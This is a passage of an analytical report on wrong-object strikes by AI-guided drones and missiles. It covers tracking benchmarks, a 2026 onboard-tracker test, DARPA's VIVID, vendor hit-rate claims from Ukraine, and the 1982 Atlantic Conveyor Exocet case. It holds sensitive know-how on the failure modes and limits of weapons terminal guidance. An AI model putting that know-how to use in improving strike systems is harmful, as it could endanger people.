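Other benchmarks follow every object in the picture and give each one a label, so they can count wrong identities directly. The oldest common score is MOTA (multiple object tracking accuracy):

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false boxes + identity switches) / number of true boxes

An *identity switch* occurs when an object's label changes. IDF1 instead pairs each true object with a single track for the whole video, choosing the pairing that gives the most correct boxes. Then:

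IDF1 = 2 × correct boxes / (2 × correct boxes + tracker's unmatched boxes + unmatched true boxes)

HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy) gives equal weight to finding objects and to keeping their labels:

HOTA = √(detection accuracy × association accuracy)

Detection accuracy is the number of correct boxes divided by the sum of correct, false and missed boxes. Association accuracy is an average over all correct boxes. For each one, the software counts the frames in which that object and that track coincide, then divides by the sum of those frames, the frames in which the object has another label, and the frames in which the track is on another object. The published HOTA score also averages over a range of overlap thresholds.

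Suppose software tracks both trucks throughout the 60-second clip but swaps their labels at 57 seconds. In a second clip, it swaps them at 20 seconds and swaps them back at 40.

| Measure | Labels exchanged at 57 s | Exchanged at 20 s, back at 40 s |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames with the right label | 95% | 67% |
| MOTA | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| IDF1 | 95% | 67% |
| HOTA | 93% | 63% |
| Truck that a weapon would hit | The wrong one | The designated one |

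IDF1 and HOTA are much better than MOTA at detecting a mix-up, but both give a higher score to the clip that ends with a wrong-object strike. Neither gives extra weight to the last frame, because they were designed for surveillance, traffic and sports video, where no frame matters more than another.

MOTA gives little weight to identity switches. On a leaderboard run by MOTChallenge, a benchmark consisting mainly of pedestrian videos, FastTracker has a MOTA of 79.1 with 290 identity switches, and FeatureSORT has 78.3 with 1,336. The leaderboard's figures imply about 182,000 true boxes, so FeatureSORT's additional 1,046 switches lower its MOTA by only 0.6 points. IDF1 separates the two trackers more clearly, at 81.0 for FastTracker and 76.8 for FeatureSORT.

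The same benchmark also reports how many objects are "mostly tracked", meaning tracked for at least 80% of the time they are in the video. According to *MOTChallenge 2015* (2015), the label does not have to stay the same for this measure. A truck whose label changes at every crossing can therefore count as mostly tracked.

Keeping track of each object's identity is harder from the air, partly because the viewpoint changes often. *Tracking the Unstable* notes that these changes make the similarity scores used for matching unstable.

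### Mean time between failures

Carr and Collins (2016), in *Assessing Tracking Performance in Complex Scenarios Using Mean Time Between Failures*, found that a dummy algorithm that does no tracking scores well under most existing measures. They proposed measuring how long the software runs, on average, before it loses an object or confuses its identity, just as engineers measure the average time between machine failures.

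This figure is the easiest to apply to an attack. If failures come at a constant rate, the chance of at least one during a run of *t* seconds is:

1 − e^(−*t* / mean time between failures)

A 500-metre run at 25 metres a second takes 20 seconds. If the tracker's mean time between failures is one minute, 28% of runs contain a failure. If the mean is ten minutes, 3% do, and getting down to 1% requires a mean of about 33 minutes. Few benchmark videos are that long, so a developer would have to combine many short ones.

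The constant rate is doubtful because a tracker that averages ten minutes between failures on steady video from high altitude may do much worse in the last three seconds of a dive. The figure also counts a lost target and a swap as one failure each, although an operator can often see that a lock has dropped but may not notice a swap.

### Testing trackers at the speed of a drone's computer

Borne, Notin and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications*, designed a test for trackers that have to run on board a drone. Most of the team work at the French-German Research Institute of Saint-Louis, which does defence research, or at nearby universities. The French defence ministry's innovation agency paid for the work.

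In the usual test, a tracker processes every frame, however long that takes. On a drone, new frames arrive while the tracker is still working on an old one. The 2026 protocol simulates this delay. If a tracker processes ten frames a second and the camera delivers thirty, the software gives it every third frame, releases each output one step late and keeps the box in place until the next output. The researcher sets the tracker's speed by hand, so the result does not depend on the computer running the test.

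The protocol also measures failure, using the *normalized time to failure*. A tracker fails at the first frame in which its box and the true box do not overlap at all. The score is that frame's number divided by the length of the video, averaged over all videos, and a tracker that never fails scores 100%. Borne and colleagues chose this measure for situations in which nobody can restart the tracker, and because lucky recoveries raise ordinary scores. In a recorded video, the camera keeps following the target even after the tracker has lost it, so the tracker may come across the target again as its search wanders, but on a homing drone the camera turns towards whatever the tracker is following.

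The researchers tested two trackers, OSTrack and MixFormerV2, on UAV123 and VTUAV, two collections of videos filmed from drones. Both trackers are built on transformers, a type of neural network that compares all parts of a picture with one another. Only about 20% of the UAV123 videos and 12% of the VTUAV videos contain an occlusion, so the researchers made a harder version of UAV123 in which artificial rectangles, ellipses and irregular shapes slide across the target. They ran the tests on an A100 data-centre processor and then on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and drones.

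The results on the harder videos were as follows. Success rate is the share of frames in which the boxes overlap sufficiently.

| Test | OSTrack: success rate | OSTrack: time to failure | MixFormerV2: success rate | MixFormerV2: time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame, no time limit | 75.9% | 72.7% | 78.2% | 68.8% |
| Simulated, 30 frames a second | 73.3% | 70.1% | 75.8% | 67.2% |
| Simulated, 10 frames a second | 57.9% | 50.9% | 60.8% | 44.5% |
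| On the Jetson, about 11 frames a second | 58.6% | 51.0% | 63.8% | 51.0% |

The usual test therefore overstated the success rate on the small computer by 14 to 17 points and the time to failure by 18 to 22. When Borne and colleagues set the simulation to each tracker's real speed, its average error relative to the Jetson's results was 6.4 times smaller for the success rate and 4.7 times smaller for the time to failure.

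Most of the loss comes from the tracker's speed. With the wide-angle camera in the earlier example, a vehicle 100 metres away is 16 pixels wide. If the drone turns at 30 degrees a second, the picture shifts by about 17 pixels in a tenth of a second, so a box that stays still for that long ends up completely off the vehicle, even though the tracker has not confused the vehicle with anything else. Videos with rapid motion gave the worst results in the ten-frame simulation, with a time to failure of 16.1% for OSTrack and 14.9% for MixFormerV2.

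Borne and colleagues tried to fill the gaps between the trackers' outputs with a Kalman filter that also corrects for the camera's own movement. In the simulation this raised OSTrack's time to failure from 50.9% to 60.0% and MixFormerV2's from 44.5% to 60.3%. Without the correction for camera movement, MixFormerV2 reached only 48.1%. On the Jetson the gain disappeared. OSTrack went from 51.0% to 51.3%, and MixFormerV2 fell from 51.0% to 49.8%. The researchers attribute this to the delay in passing messages between the separate programs on the computer, which varies, whereas they had tuned the filter for a constant delay.

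The protocol measures loss of the target, and its score cannot show how many failures were swaps onto another object. Time to failure was better on videos with distractors than on the average video (for OSTrack, 60.6% against 50.9%), possibly because the distractors were easy to tell apart from the target. A box that has slid almost entirely onto the neighbouring vehicle still passes if it touches the target's true box. During the artificial occlusions, the true box stays on the hidden target, so a tracker gets credit for guessing the target's position but none for reporting that it is out of sight.

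In the 57-second example, the normalized time to failure is 95%, the same as the share of correct frames, unless the two trucks' boxes overlap. A simpler measure for a weapon would be the share of runs that end with the track on the designated object. Any benchmark with a true box for every frame could report this, but its videos would have to end the way an attack does.

### From test videos to field footage

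Delay is only one difference between a benchmark and an attack. For several others, a measured drop exists.

**Tiny targets.** Wen and colleagues calculate that a drone covering 10 by 10 pixels of a full-HD picture shrinks to about 3 by 3 when the software reduces the picture to the input size of standard detectors. Keeping the full picture slowed their large detector from 49 frames a second to fewer than 7 on a Jetson Orin Nano. The smallest detector of the same family ran at about 23 frames a second with the full picture, but it put the track within 20 pixels of the target in 41.2% of frames, against 91.5% for the large one. A detector small enough to keep up with the video may therefore be too weak to find distant targets.

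With no time limit, the artificial occluding shapes in the 2026 test lowered OSTrack's success rate from 82.8% to 75.9%. Borne and colleagues did not test smoke, which is probably worse than a sliding rectangle because it has no clear edge, changes shape and can cover the target and its surroundings for many seconds.

**Vibration and blur.** *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge*, which describes a large collection of drone videos, lists motion blur, changing viewpoint and changing scale among the main differences from fixed surveillance cameras. Borne and colleagues warn that blur, darkness and fog also weaken their estimate of the camera's movement. The rapid-motion results come closest to measuring a drop in performance, but they combine the effects of blur and tracker delay.

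The effect of noisy or compressed video depends on where the tracker runs. Onboard software gets the picture directly from the camera, before the radio link degrades it, so compression mainly harms the operator's view when designating the target. Software in a ground station has to work with the degraded video. The 2026 test added no noise or compression to the benchmark videos.

**Camouflage.** Wen and colleagues report that the edges of drifting clouds can gradually pull a tracker off a drone in flight because the two look alike to the software. This natural effect resembles camouflage, but they give no separate score for it. Public datasets rarely include vehicles that crews have deliberately hidden with paint or netting.

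**Thermal video.** VTUAV pairs ordinary video with thermal video, but the 2026 test used only the ordinary video. Its scores therefore do not carry over to a night attack, where a warm engine may be the only feature that stands out and two running trucks may look the same. Six of the test's seven researchers had published a military aerial collection with both kinds of video in 2025, but they did not use it in this test.

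**Growth in apparent size.** In the drone collections, much of the change in scale comes from aircraft flying at different heights, while an attacking drone flies straight at its target. If the tracker gives ten answers a second, and each is a tenth of a second old on arrival and then held for another tenth, the box reflects a distance 2.5 to 5 metres greater than the real one. The vehicle has grown by 10% to 20% since the tracker saw it when the drone is 25 metres away, and by 25% to 50% at 10 metres. After growth of 50%, a fixed box has only two-thirds of the vehicle's width and height and covers less than half its area.

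Real footage does not always lower the score. Wen and colleagues used their own ground station to record eight videos of an FPV drone. Their system was on target in 87.1% of those frames, compared with 88.9% on the public collection. But they chose the camera and flew the target themselves, so the conditions were very different from tracking an opponent who hides behind smoke or trees.

### DARPA's VIVID programme

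A tracker can follow one truck steadily after a gap in the track without anyone having checked that it is the right truck. In the 2000s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme on that check called Video Verification of Identity (VIVID). *Battlefields that see* (Strat, 2003) introduced it as a way to track moving vehicles automatically from a moving aircraft and to search the area around them for other people or vehicles.

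DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2005) describes work to automate strikes by unmanned aircraft on moving targets. The software was to track several vehicles through dense traffic, recognise a previously seen vehicle by its "fingerprint", and look for non-combatants near the target. DARPA planned a demonstration in which video from aircraft would guide precision weapons in a semi-automated attack, and repeated that plan in its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2006).

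VIVID had one module to track multiple targets, another to confirm identity, and a third to look for moving objects near the intended strike. The software built its model of a vehicle during the flight, so it did not need a picture of the vehicle in advance.

Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Video Verification of Identity* explains how one version of the identity check worked:

- While the tracker follows the vehicle, the software picks out small regions of its image that remain recognisable when the viewpoint changes.
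- It describes each region by its colours, brightness and edges, and stores the descriptions as a model.
- After a gap, it compares the candidates in the new video with the model and gives each an overall score.
- It selects the candidate with the best score.

If the right vehicle has gone, the last step can select the wrong one, just as ordinary re-detection can. *Vehicle Fingerprinting for Reacquisition and Tracking in Videos* (Guo, Hsu and colleagues, 2005) instead takes a fingerprint from a whole sequence of frames and estimates the likelihood that two sequences show the same vehicle or different ones, so software of this kind can reject every candidate.

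In the earlier example of a truck lost in smoke, the tracker re-locked on the right truck in 45% of cases and on a wrong vehicle in 22.5%. If a separate identity check accepted the right truck 90% of the time and a wrong vehicle 10% of the time, right re-locks would fall to 40.5% and wrong ones to 2.25%. About one re-lock in 19 would then be wrong, instead of one in three. This assumes that the check's errors are independent of the detector's. If both rely on the same colours and shapes, a vehicle that the detector mistakes for the right truck will often pass the check too. If half of the wrong vehicles pass, more than one re-lock in five is still wrong.

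DARPA had a centre at the Air Force Research Laboratory regularly evaluate the identity module under varied conditions during the programme's two-year first phase. Other researchers also used video from the programme. *Vehicle and Person Tracking in Aerial Videos* describes two Sarnoff Corporation trackers that were run on a large set of this video, and reports their scores from an evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *An Open Source Tracking Testbed and Evaluation Web Site* (Collins, Zhou and Teh, 2005) describes a website that provided test videos with known answers and scored uploaded results. Robert Collins later co-wrote the proposal to measure mean time between failures.

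The difficulties that Carnegie Mellon listed still apply to a small drone. After the gap, the vehicle may show the camera a different side, or the light may have changed. The first sequence may show too little variety to build a good model, and the vehicle may cover too few pixels. VIVID's aircraft could watch a vehicle for some time before a strike, but when an FPV pilot locks on at 250 metres, the software has about ten seconds to learn what distinguishes the vehicle from the next one.

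## Terminal-guidance modules in Ukraine: hit rates and reported failures

The war in Ukraine has produced the largest body of field experience with operator-chosen locks. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) reports that NORDA Dynamics had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 of its Underdog guidance modules by the end of 2025. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and to 2026 for fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys far behind the front. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, according to the Ukrainian news report *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (Шподарева, 2026). The report doesn't give the number of attacks, so the tenfold rise reflects wider use and does not measure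 accuracy.

With Underdog, the pilot flies almost to the target, places a square cursor over an object, checks a stabilised close-up in a small window and selects "pixel lock". Early versions could steer for the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the fifth version could do so for 2,000 metres. The longer lock range helps against jamming, but at 25 metres a second it also lengthens the automated run from 16 seconds to 80. If a tracker loses its target or swaps to another once every ten minutes on average, the chance of this happening during the run rises from about 3% to 12%.

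### The claimed rates

Most published hit rates, and some of the low figures for manual flying, come from people who sell guidance systems. Andrii Shtepa, whose estimate appears in Militarnyi's *Ukraine creates self-homing FPV drones*, co-owned a company that was developing such a drone. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who gave his figure to the news site WhoWhatWhy, heads The Fourth Law, which makes one of the modules described at the start. CSIS's baseline is better because it asked front-line operators.

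Euromaidan Press relayed a claim about guided attacks that Hambling's Forbes article attributed to unnamed developers. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives The Fourth Law's own figures for its TFL-1 module. The hit rate for the Bumblebee, an attack quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, comes from a sales pamphlet described in a New York Times investigation, which the trade blog DroneXL summarised. In Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, Ryan Tseng, president of the US company Shield AI, gave a figure for munitions that use its Hivemind software in "real conflicts", which may include conflicts outside Ukraine.

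One high figure from the Russian side is for the Hornet, a fixed-wing drone from the same Schmidt venture as the Bumblebee. It appears in *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a France 24 article republished by Modern Ghana.

| Claimed rate | What it describes | Speaker and date | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | Ukrainian FPV drones | Andrii Shtepa, AirUnit | Was developing a self-homing drone |
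| About 10% | Attack drones under human control | Yaroslav Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law, 2025 | Sells guidance modules |
| 10–15%, or 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Missions with small, cheap FPV drones | Front-line operators, early 2025 | Fly the drones |
| 70–80% | Drones that steer themselves on the last stretch | Research institute, early 2025 | Relied partly on makers for information |
| 80% | Drones with AI guidance | Unnamed developers, March 2025 | Develop them |
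| About 80%, and 2 to 4 times the mission success | Drones with TFL-1 | The Fourth Law, from July 2025 | Sells the module |
| Over 70% | Direct hits by the Bumblebee | Sales pamphlet, 2025 | Sells the drone |
| Above 80% | The Hornet | Russian Telegram channel, 2026 | Analyses the enemy's drones |
| 75% or higher | Munitions with Hivemind | Ryan Tseng, June 2026 | Sells the software |

The high figures agree closely but are not independent. CSIS interviewed both The Fourth Law and Shield AI for its study, so its 70–80% figure may partly reflect what the makers claim elsewhere.

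Some 80% figures describe target recognition rather than hits. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that his company's software identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty (*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). The Fourth Law claims about 80% accuracy for a module that recognises long-range Shahed drones in thermal video.

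### Hits per launch and hits per lock

The Fourth Law's two claims for TFL-1, an 80% hit rate and two to four times the hit rate of manual drones, seem to conflict. Azhnyuk says about 10% of manual drones hit their targets, which would put TFL-1 at only 20–40%. The claims are consistent if 80% is the share of *locks* that end in a hit and the other figure counts every mission. In that case, only 25–50% of missions reach a lock. This is plausible, since Euromaidan Press cites Hambling's estimate that jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach the target. Alternatively, the company may have compared its module with better pilots, who already hit 20–40% of the time.

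The 10–15% hit rate for manual control covers whole missions, including those that jamming ended early, so comparing it with a rate per lock makes guidance look better than it is. *Robot war is delayed*, an article by Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko based on interviews with pilots, makers and officials, cites one Ukrainian operator who said that under heavy jamming a drone cannot even fly to the target. The operator still preferred guided drones, mainly because they keep flying when hills or the curve of the Earth block the radio signal.

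The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS estimates that automatic navigation makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, which is true compared with a manual success rate of about 20%. Compared with the 30–50% that highly skilled pilots achieve, success is only 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely. "Michael", who commands the Typhoon drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, disputed that there was any gain over the best pilots, saying that a skilled pilot with well-configured equipment can also reach 80%.

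What counts as a hit also varies. DroneXL reports that in April 2025 a Bumblebee struck a Russian armoured vehicle, which kept moving until a second Bumblebee immobilised it. Both drones hit their target, but it took two to stop one vehicle. The New York Times describes another attack in which a Bumblebee locked onto a warehouse where an enemy drone team was believed to be hiding, lost contact with its pilot and hit an outside wall. The drone hit the building the crew had chosen, whether or not anyone was inside. A single hit rate may also cover both large, stationary buildings and trucks in convoys, which are much harder to track.

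### Tests against a single vehicle

In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, published the results of a trial of terminal-guidance modules from seven makers. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, find a moving light armoured vehicle and lock onto it from at least 500 metres away. The pilot then took both hands off the controls. Each maker had up to three attempts and passed if it hit the vehicle at least twice. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their modules for purchase.

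The ministry is a buyer, so its result is better evidence than a sales pamphlet. But three attempts are a coarse test. If a module hits with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of passing is:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If all seven modules were equally good, the trial would have gone as follows:

| True hit rate | Chance that a given maker passes | Chance that at least six of seven pass |
|---|---|---|
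| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 65% | 23% |
| 70% | 78% | 53% |
| 80% | 90% | 84% |

The outcome therefore fits the claimed hit rates of 70–80% well and would be surprising if the true rate were 50%. This applies only to trial conditions, and the published scenario includes no jamming or second vehicle.

Two other public tests also used one vehicle each. The New York Times watched a NORDA pilot lock repeatedly onto a black SUV driving between fields. For half an hour the driver's turns did not break the lock, and the pilot retook control just before each impact. The newspaper noted the low speeds, daylight, clear view and lack of traffic. WhoWhatWhy saw The Fourth Law's drone dive at an old Lada fitted with protective nets on a test road near Kyiv.

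In these tests a tracker could lose the vehicle or drift onto the road, but there was no similar vehicle nearby for it to swap to, so a module that swapped targets every time two trucks crossed could still have passed all three tests. To measure swaps, a trial would need to use several vehicles of the same model, record which one the pilot marked, and have them cross paths during the approach.

### What users report

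The Typhoon commander had tested AI guidance a couple of times by March 2025 and called the results "quite inconclusive". The drone could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from its background, and finding targets was especially hard in summer. Euromaidan Press adds that the software had trouble following soldiers in woodland. Both problems would be expected from the drift experiments, since leaves fill part of the marked region. The commander thought the function would be most useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads, where the background is plain.

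Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko quote a drone maker who had tested machine vision for almost two years and said it worked "mediocrely" for almost everyone. It worked well on fixed-wing drones, which fly long distances and lose their video link near the ground. On quadcopters it handled moving targets poorly, and the cameras were not good enough to recognise a target at 500 metres. With the wide-angle camera in the earlier example, a vehicle at that distance is three pixels wide.

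Brave1 gave them three drawbacks of its own:

- The cameras are too poor for machine vision to capture objects correctly.
- The operator cannot direct the drone to a particular point, such as a weak spot on a tank.
- It is difficult to fit new modules to drones that makers have already built.

The first of these is the most directly relevant to wrong-object strikes. If the image is too coarse to separate a vehicle from a bush beside it, the lock may include both from the start. The second occurs because the system follows the object as a whole, and it reduces the damage even when the system is tracking the right object.

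The developers of the VGI-9 module told the two journalists that more than 40 Ukrainian teams were building guidance systems, and that many rushed unfinished products to the army. Complaints about one module may therefore not apply to another. Modules also changed quickly, and one developer released updates every few weeks.

Reports from 2026 still describe detection problems. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that human pilots spotted, even though developers had trained the software on footage of Russian tanks in fields. A National Guard programmer who goes by "Jack" said that locking often depends on how many pixels the target covers, and that reliability drops quickly when it covers only a few.

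Dmitry Kuzyakin, a designer at the Russian centre that had examined a downed Bumblebee the year before, made a similar point in November 2026. He said that a neural network can recognise military equipment, but that an experienced FPV operator can work out from indirect signs where a camouflaged vehicle is hidden, according to Life.ru's *Танк в кустах — тупик для робота* (2026).

A Ukrainian user gave the opposite impression in October 2026. Мартищенко's Radio Svoboda article *«Знайшов – уразив»* quotes the user as saying that you may not even see a target while the AI sees it from a kilometre away and boxes it. Both accounts can be true, since software may be good at finding a small truck on an open road and bad at finding a tank under branches. But a pilot who locks onto a boxed object too small to make out is trusting the software to have identified a target correctly. Comparing the designated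 object with the object struck would then show only that the drone hit what the software had boxed.

Most of these complaints are about finding a target or getting a lock, but two are about poor tracking of moving targets and poor separation of the target from the background after lock. Either problem could put the track on the wrong object, but the people quoted do not say what the drones hit when they failed. None of the pilots, makers and officials in these Ukrainian, Russian and English accounts describes a lock jumping from one object to another, and the closest case is still the Lancet's debris strike.

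### The mark that finds a car

A Ukrainian pilot's account to Reuters suggests that the operator's mark does not always determine which object the system tracks. The pilot, call sign Mex, had attacked what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said the strike would have been impossible without guidance. Mex said the system tracks a target and also has a "memory bank" of things it has learned to recognise, such as motorcycles and cars. If Mex were to "set a pinpoint 2-3 kilometres away from the car during approach", the system would adjust to the car (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*).

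The "memory bank" holds what the software learned about cars in general during training, unlike the memory in trackers such as SAM 2, which holds past frames.

The distance could mean either that the drone was two to three kilometres from the car when the pilot placed the mark, or that the mark itself was that far from the car on the ground. The first is more likely because it fits the phrase "during approach" and the Underdog's 2,000-metre range, whereas the second would mean that the drone had to search several square kilometres for a car.

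Even under the first reading, the pilot could hardly have marked the car precisely. With the same wide-angle camera, a five-metre car is 0.8 pixels wide at two kilometres and 0.5 at three, so it has no outline to store as a template. The drone probably flies towards the marked place first, then moves its lock to a car when its detection software recognises one nearby.

The software would then use its learned categories to select an object at the place the operator marked. At 2.5 kilometres, each pixel covers almost 8 metres, so a mark that is five pixels off lands 39 metres from the intended point. On a road where cars drive 40 metres apart, that is enough to put the mark on the next car.

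If the software locks onto a car next to the intended one, this is not a track swap, because the tracker never held the intended car. The pilot sees a box close around a car and has no obvious reason to doubt that it is the right one. Here the software works more like a missile that locks onto something in its acquisition basket than like a tracker following pixels the pilot marked.

Like the Lancet's vehicle recognition, learned categories could reduce drift onto the background, but they would not prevent a swap to another car and may even make one more likely.

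The categories may also be broader than "military target". CSIS describes a kit from the Ukrainian company ZIR System that detects targets by itself, locks on from a kilometre away and recognises infantry, armoured vehicles and tanks, but also civilian cars and minivans. Soldiers in Ukraine use ordinary cars and vans, so a developer has reason to include them, but the category alone doesn't distinguish a van carrying soldiers from a civilian one. If a lock moved from the first to the second, the software would detect nothing unusual.

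### Strikes on civilians

When a guided drone destroys a civilian vehicle, the operator may have designated it intentionally, so the strike alone is not evidence of a tracking error. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) writes that Russian FPV drones hit clearly civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari", and that Russian forces appear to choose such targets on purpose. A United Nations inquiry concluded that these tactics in southern Ukraine amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

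The case for intent is strongest when a pilot steers by live video until impact and can see what the drone is about to hit. It is weaker when the drone flies its last kilometre without a link, because it may hit a different vehicle from the one the operator marked.

Both governments have an interest in how such cases look, since the attacker can blame software for a deliberate strike and the other side can call an accident deliberate. Neither account is verified until someone compares the moment of designation with the impact. Robert Hamilton, a retired US Army officer, told WhoWhatWhy that Ukraine could face problems with its allies if videos emerged of its drones striking civilians. That would also give Ukraine a reason not to publish such footage.

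### How often?

None of the makers, officers and researchers behind these hit rates separates a miss from a wrong-object strike. A module with an 80% hit rate could therefore be almost free of tracking errors or make many of them. In this made-up comparison, each module makes 100 attacks with a lock:

| Outcome | Module A | Module B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits the designated vehicle | 80 | 74 |
| Swaps to another enemy vehicle and hits it; the crew counts a hit | 0 | 6 |
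| Drifts onto the ground, a tree or debris and hits that | 2 | 8 |
| Stays on the right vehicle but misses | 10 | 4 |
| Loses the lock or fails to explode | 8 | 8 |
| **Reported hit rate** | **80%** | **80%** |
| **Wrong-object strikes** | **2%** | **14%** |

An 80% hit rate means that at most 20% of attacks end on the wrong object, provided crews count only hits on the designated vehicle. If they count hits on any enemy vehicle, some of those hits may be track swaps, and the share of attacks that end on the wrong object could exceed 20%. Few crews would have a military reason to record that a drone destroyed the second truck in a column when they had marked the first.

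A review of complete recordings could answer the question. For each attack, the reviewer would need an image from the moment of designation that shows the marked region, and enough later video to identify the object struck. The drone's feed may end when the link drops, so the later video often has to come from a scout drone, as it did in the warehouse attack. The sample would also have to include every attack in a period, because crews choose which videos to release.

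Ukraine's army already has some of this material. CSIS describes a system called Vezha, which lets several people watch the same reconnaissance stream and record events such as destroyed vehicles on a shared map. Matching those records with the designations in the attack drones' own video would take much more work, and drone programmers told Euromaidan Press that sorting and labelling footage is slow and expensive.

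Even a clean review would leave some doubt. Suppose that reviewers examine 100 attacks and find no wrong-object strike. If the true rate is *p* and the attacks are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time, set:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A hundred clean attacks are therefore still compatible with a rate near 3%. A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of attacks:

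| Fully reviewed attacks with no wrong-object strike | Highest rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit applies only to attacks like those in the sample. If a similar vehicle was in view in just 20 of the 100 attacks, only those 20 provide evidence on swaps, and the swap rate when look-alikes are present could still be as high as 14%.

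The lack of pilot reports of locks jumping to the wrong object is also evidence that this is not frequent, though weaker. If one attack in ten ended on the wrong object, a crew that saw the outcome of 30 attacks with a lock would have only a 4% chance of never seeing it happen. If one in a hundred did, the chance would be 74%. Several pilots and makers spoke freely about cameras, foliage and moving targets when interviewers asked what was wrong with these systems, so they would probably have mentioned frequent jumps to another vehicle.

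But some of those pilots had tried the function only a few times, and a pilot whose video has cut out cannot see a jump. The absence of jumps from their accounts is evidence against a rate of 10% or more in ordinary attacks, but almost no evidence for or against a rate of 1%.

Wrong-object strikes probably make up between a fraction of a percent and several percent of locked attacks. This estimate is a judgement from indirect evidence, not a count. The rate is likely to be near the bottom of that range for a lone vehicle on an open road, which suits the software best, and could be well above it in a column of identical trucks. For every 50,000 locked attacks, a rate of 0.3% would mean 150 strikes on something the operator had not chosen, and 3% would mean 1,500.

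## Missiles that struck something else: 1982, 1988 and 1991

Drone crews in Ukraine seldom have a reason to compare the object they marked with the object they hit. Governments have a reason to when a missile kills their own people or a neutral sailor, and official records exist for three older strikes of that kind. An Argentine attack sank a British merchant ship in 1982, a missile fired in a US Navy exercise killed a crewman on an Indian freighter in 1988, and a US Air Force missile killed seven US Marines in 1991.

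The missiles in the two ship cases used radar seekers, which have no camera and store no picture of the target. This report includes them because a radar seeker can also lose one object and lock onto another, and because these cases are better documented than drone cases.

### How an anti-ship missile finds a ship

Argentina used the French-made Exocet missile in 1982. According to the web page *The Exocet Threat*, the launching aircraft gives the missile a set of coordinates and turns for home. The missile skims the waves towards those coordinates, steering by gyroscopes, and near the end it switches on its own radar and searches for a ship. The American Harpoon works in much the same way. It flies on mid-course guidance and then uses a radar seeker to attack surface ships, according to *Harpoon*, a page from the US Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR.

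The radar sends out pulses and measures the direction, distance and strength of the echoes. A steel hull returns a much stronger echo than the sea around it, so the seeker can easily separate a ship from its background. Separating one large ship from another is much harder, because their echoes can be similar and the seeker has little other information to use.

The seeker has to search an area because the target moves while the missile is in the air. At about 300 metres a second, an Exocet takes roughly two minutes to fly 37 kilometres. A warship moving at 25 knots covers about 1.5 kilometres in that time, in a direction the pilot cannot know. The search area, or acquisition basket, therefore has to be at least three kilometres wide, and the seeker could lock onto any other ship inside it.

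### Atlantic Conveyor, 25 May 1982

The Atlantic Conveyor was a container ship that Britain had requisitioned to carry aircraft and stores to the Falklands War. On 25 May 1982 it was sailing with the aircraft carriers HMS Hermes and HMS Invincible when two Argentine Super Étendard jets attacked with Exocet missiles, and twelve men died. According to a Royal Navy (2021) account, the pilots hoped to hit a carrier, but the missiles locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor.

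Eleven months later, Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, printed the British government's explanation in a written answer from Peter Blaker, a defence minister. He wrote that the Argentines had fired at the carrier battle group and that the ships had taken standard protective measures, including firing chaff, clouds of metal-coated strips that reflect radar. He said the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and instead found the Atlantic Conveyor on the fringe of the area they were searching.

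*Atlantic Conveyor*, a website on the research of Gordon Brooks, reconstructs the attack in more detail from the bearings and positions of the ships, aircraft and missiles, and from interviews with officers who made decisions that day:

1. **First contact.** The jets flew low and climbed twice to use their own radar. The second time, it showed one small target and two large ones behind it. The pilots gave the missiles the position of the largest and launched.
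2. **Search.** About five miles from where Hermes had been, the missiles switched on their radars. By then Hermes and the frigate HMS Ambuscade had fired chaff, which a strong wind was carrying north-east.
3. **Deception.** The seekers may at first have followed a chaff cloud. By the time the missiles passed behind Ambuscade, they must have discarded it.
4. **New lock.** The seekers searched again. Hermes was directly ahead, with its bow towards them, and the Atlantic Conveyor was turning nearby. Seconds later the missiles hit the Atlantic Conveyor.

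Chaff kept the missiles from hitting the warships, but they then searched again for a target, which led them to hit the Atlantic Conveyor. Had they been able to search only once, they would probably have flown through the chaff and continued until they fell into the sea.

Witnesses support this sequence, although they could only infer what the seekers were following from the missiles' movements. Think Defence, a British defence blog, quotes a diary from HMS Brilliant, a frigate that tracked the missiles, which says the chaff "worked for a second but the missiles locked on again". People on the bridge of Hermes watched the missiles come straight at the ship's bow and veer away at the last moment. The seekers may have locked on to Hermes, but missiles still flying towards their stored coordinates would have looked the same. Blaker's statement that the missiles never acquired a warship favours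 the second explanation. If Blaker is right, the track never swapped from Hermes to the Atlantic Conveyor, and the error was that the seekers re-acquired the wrong object after the chaff.

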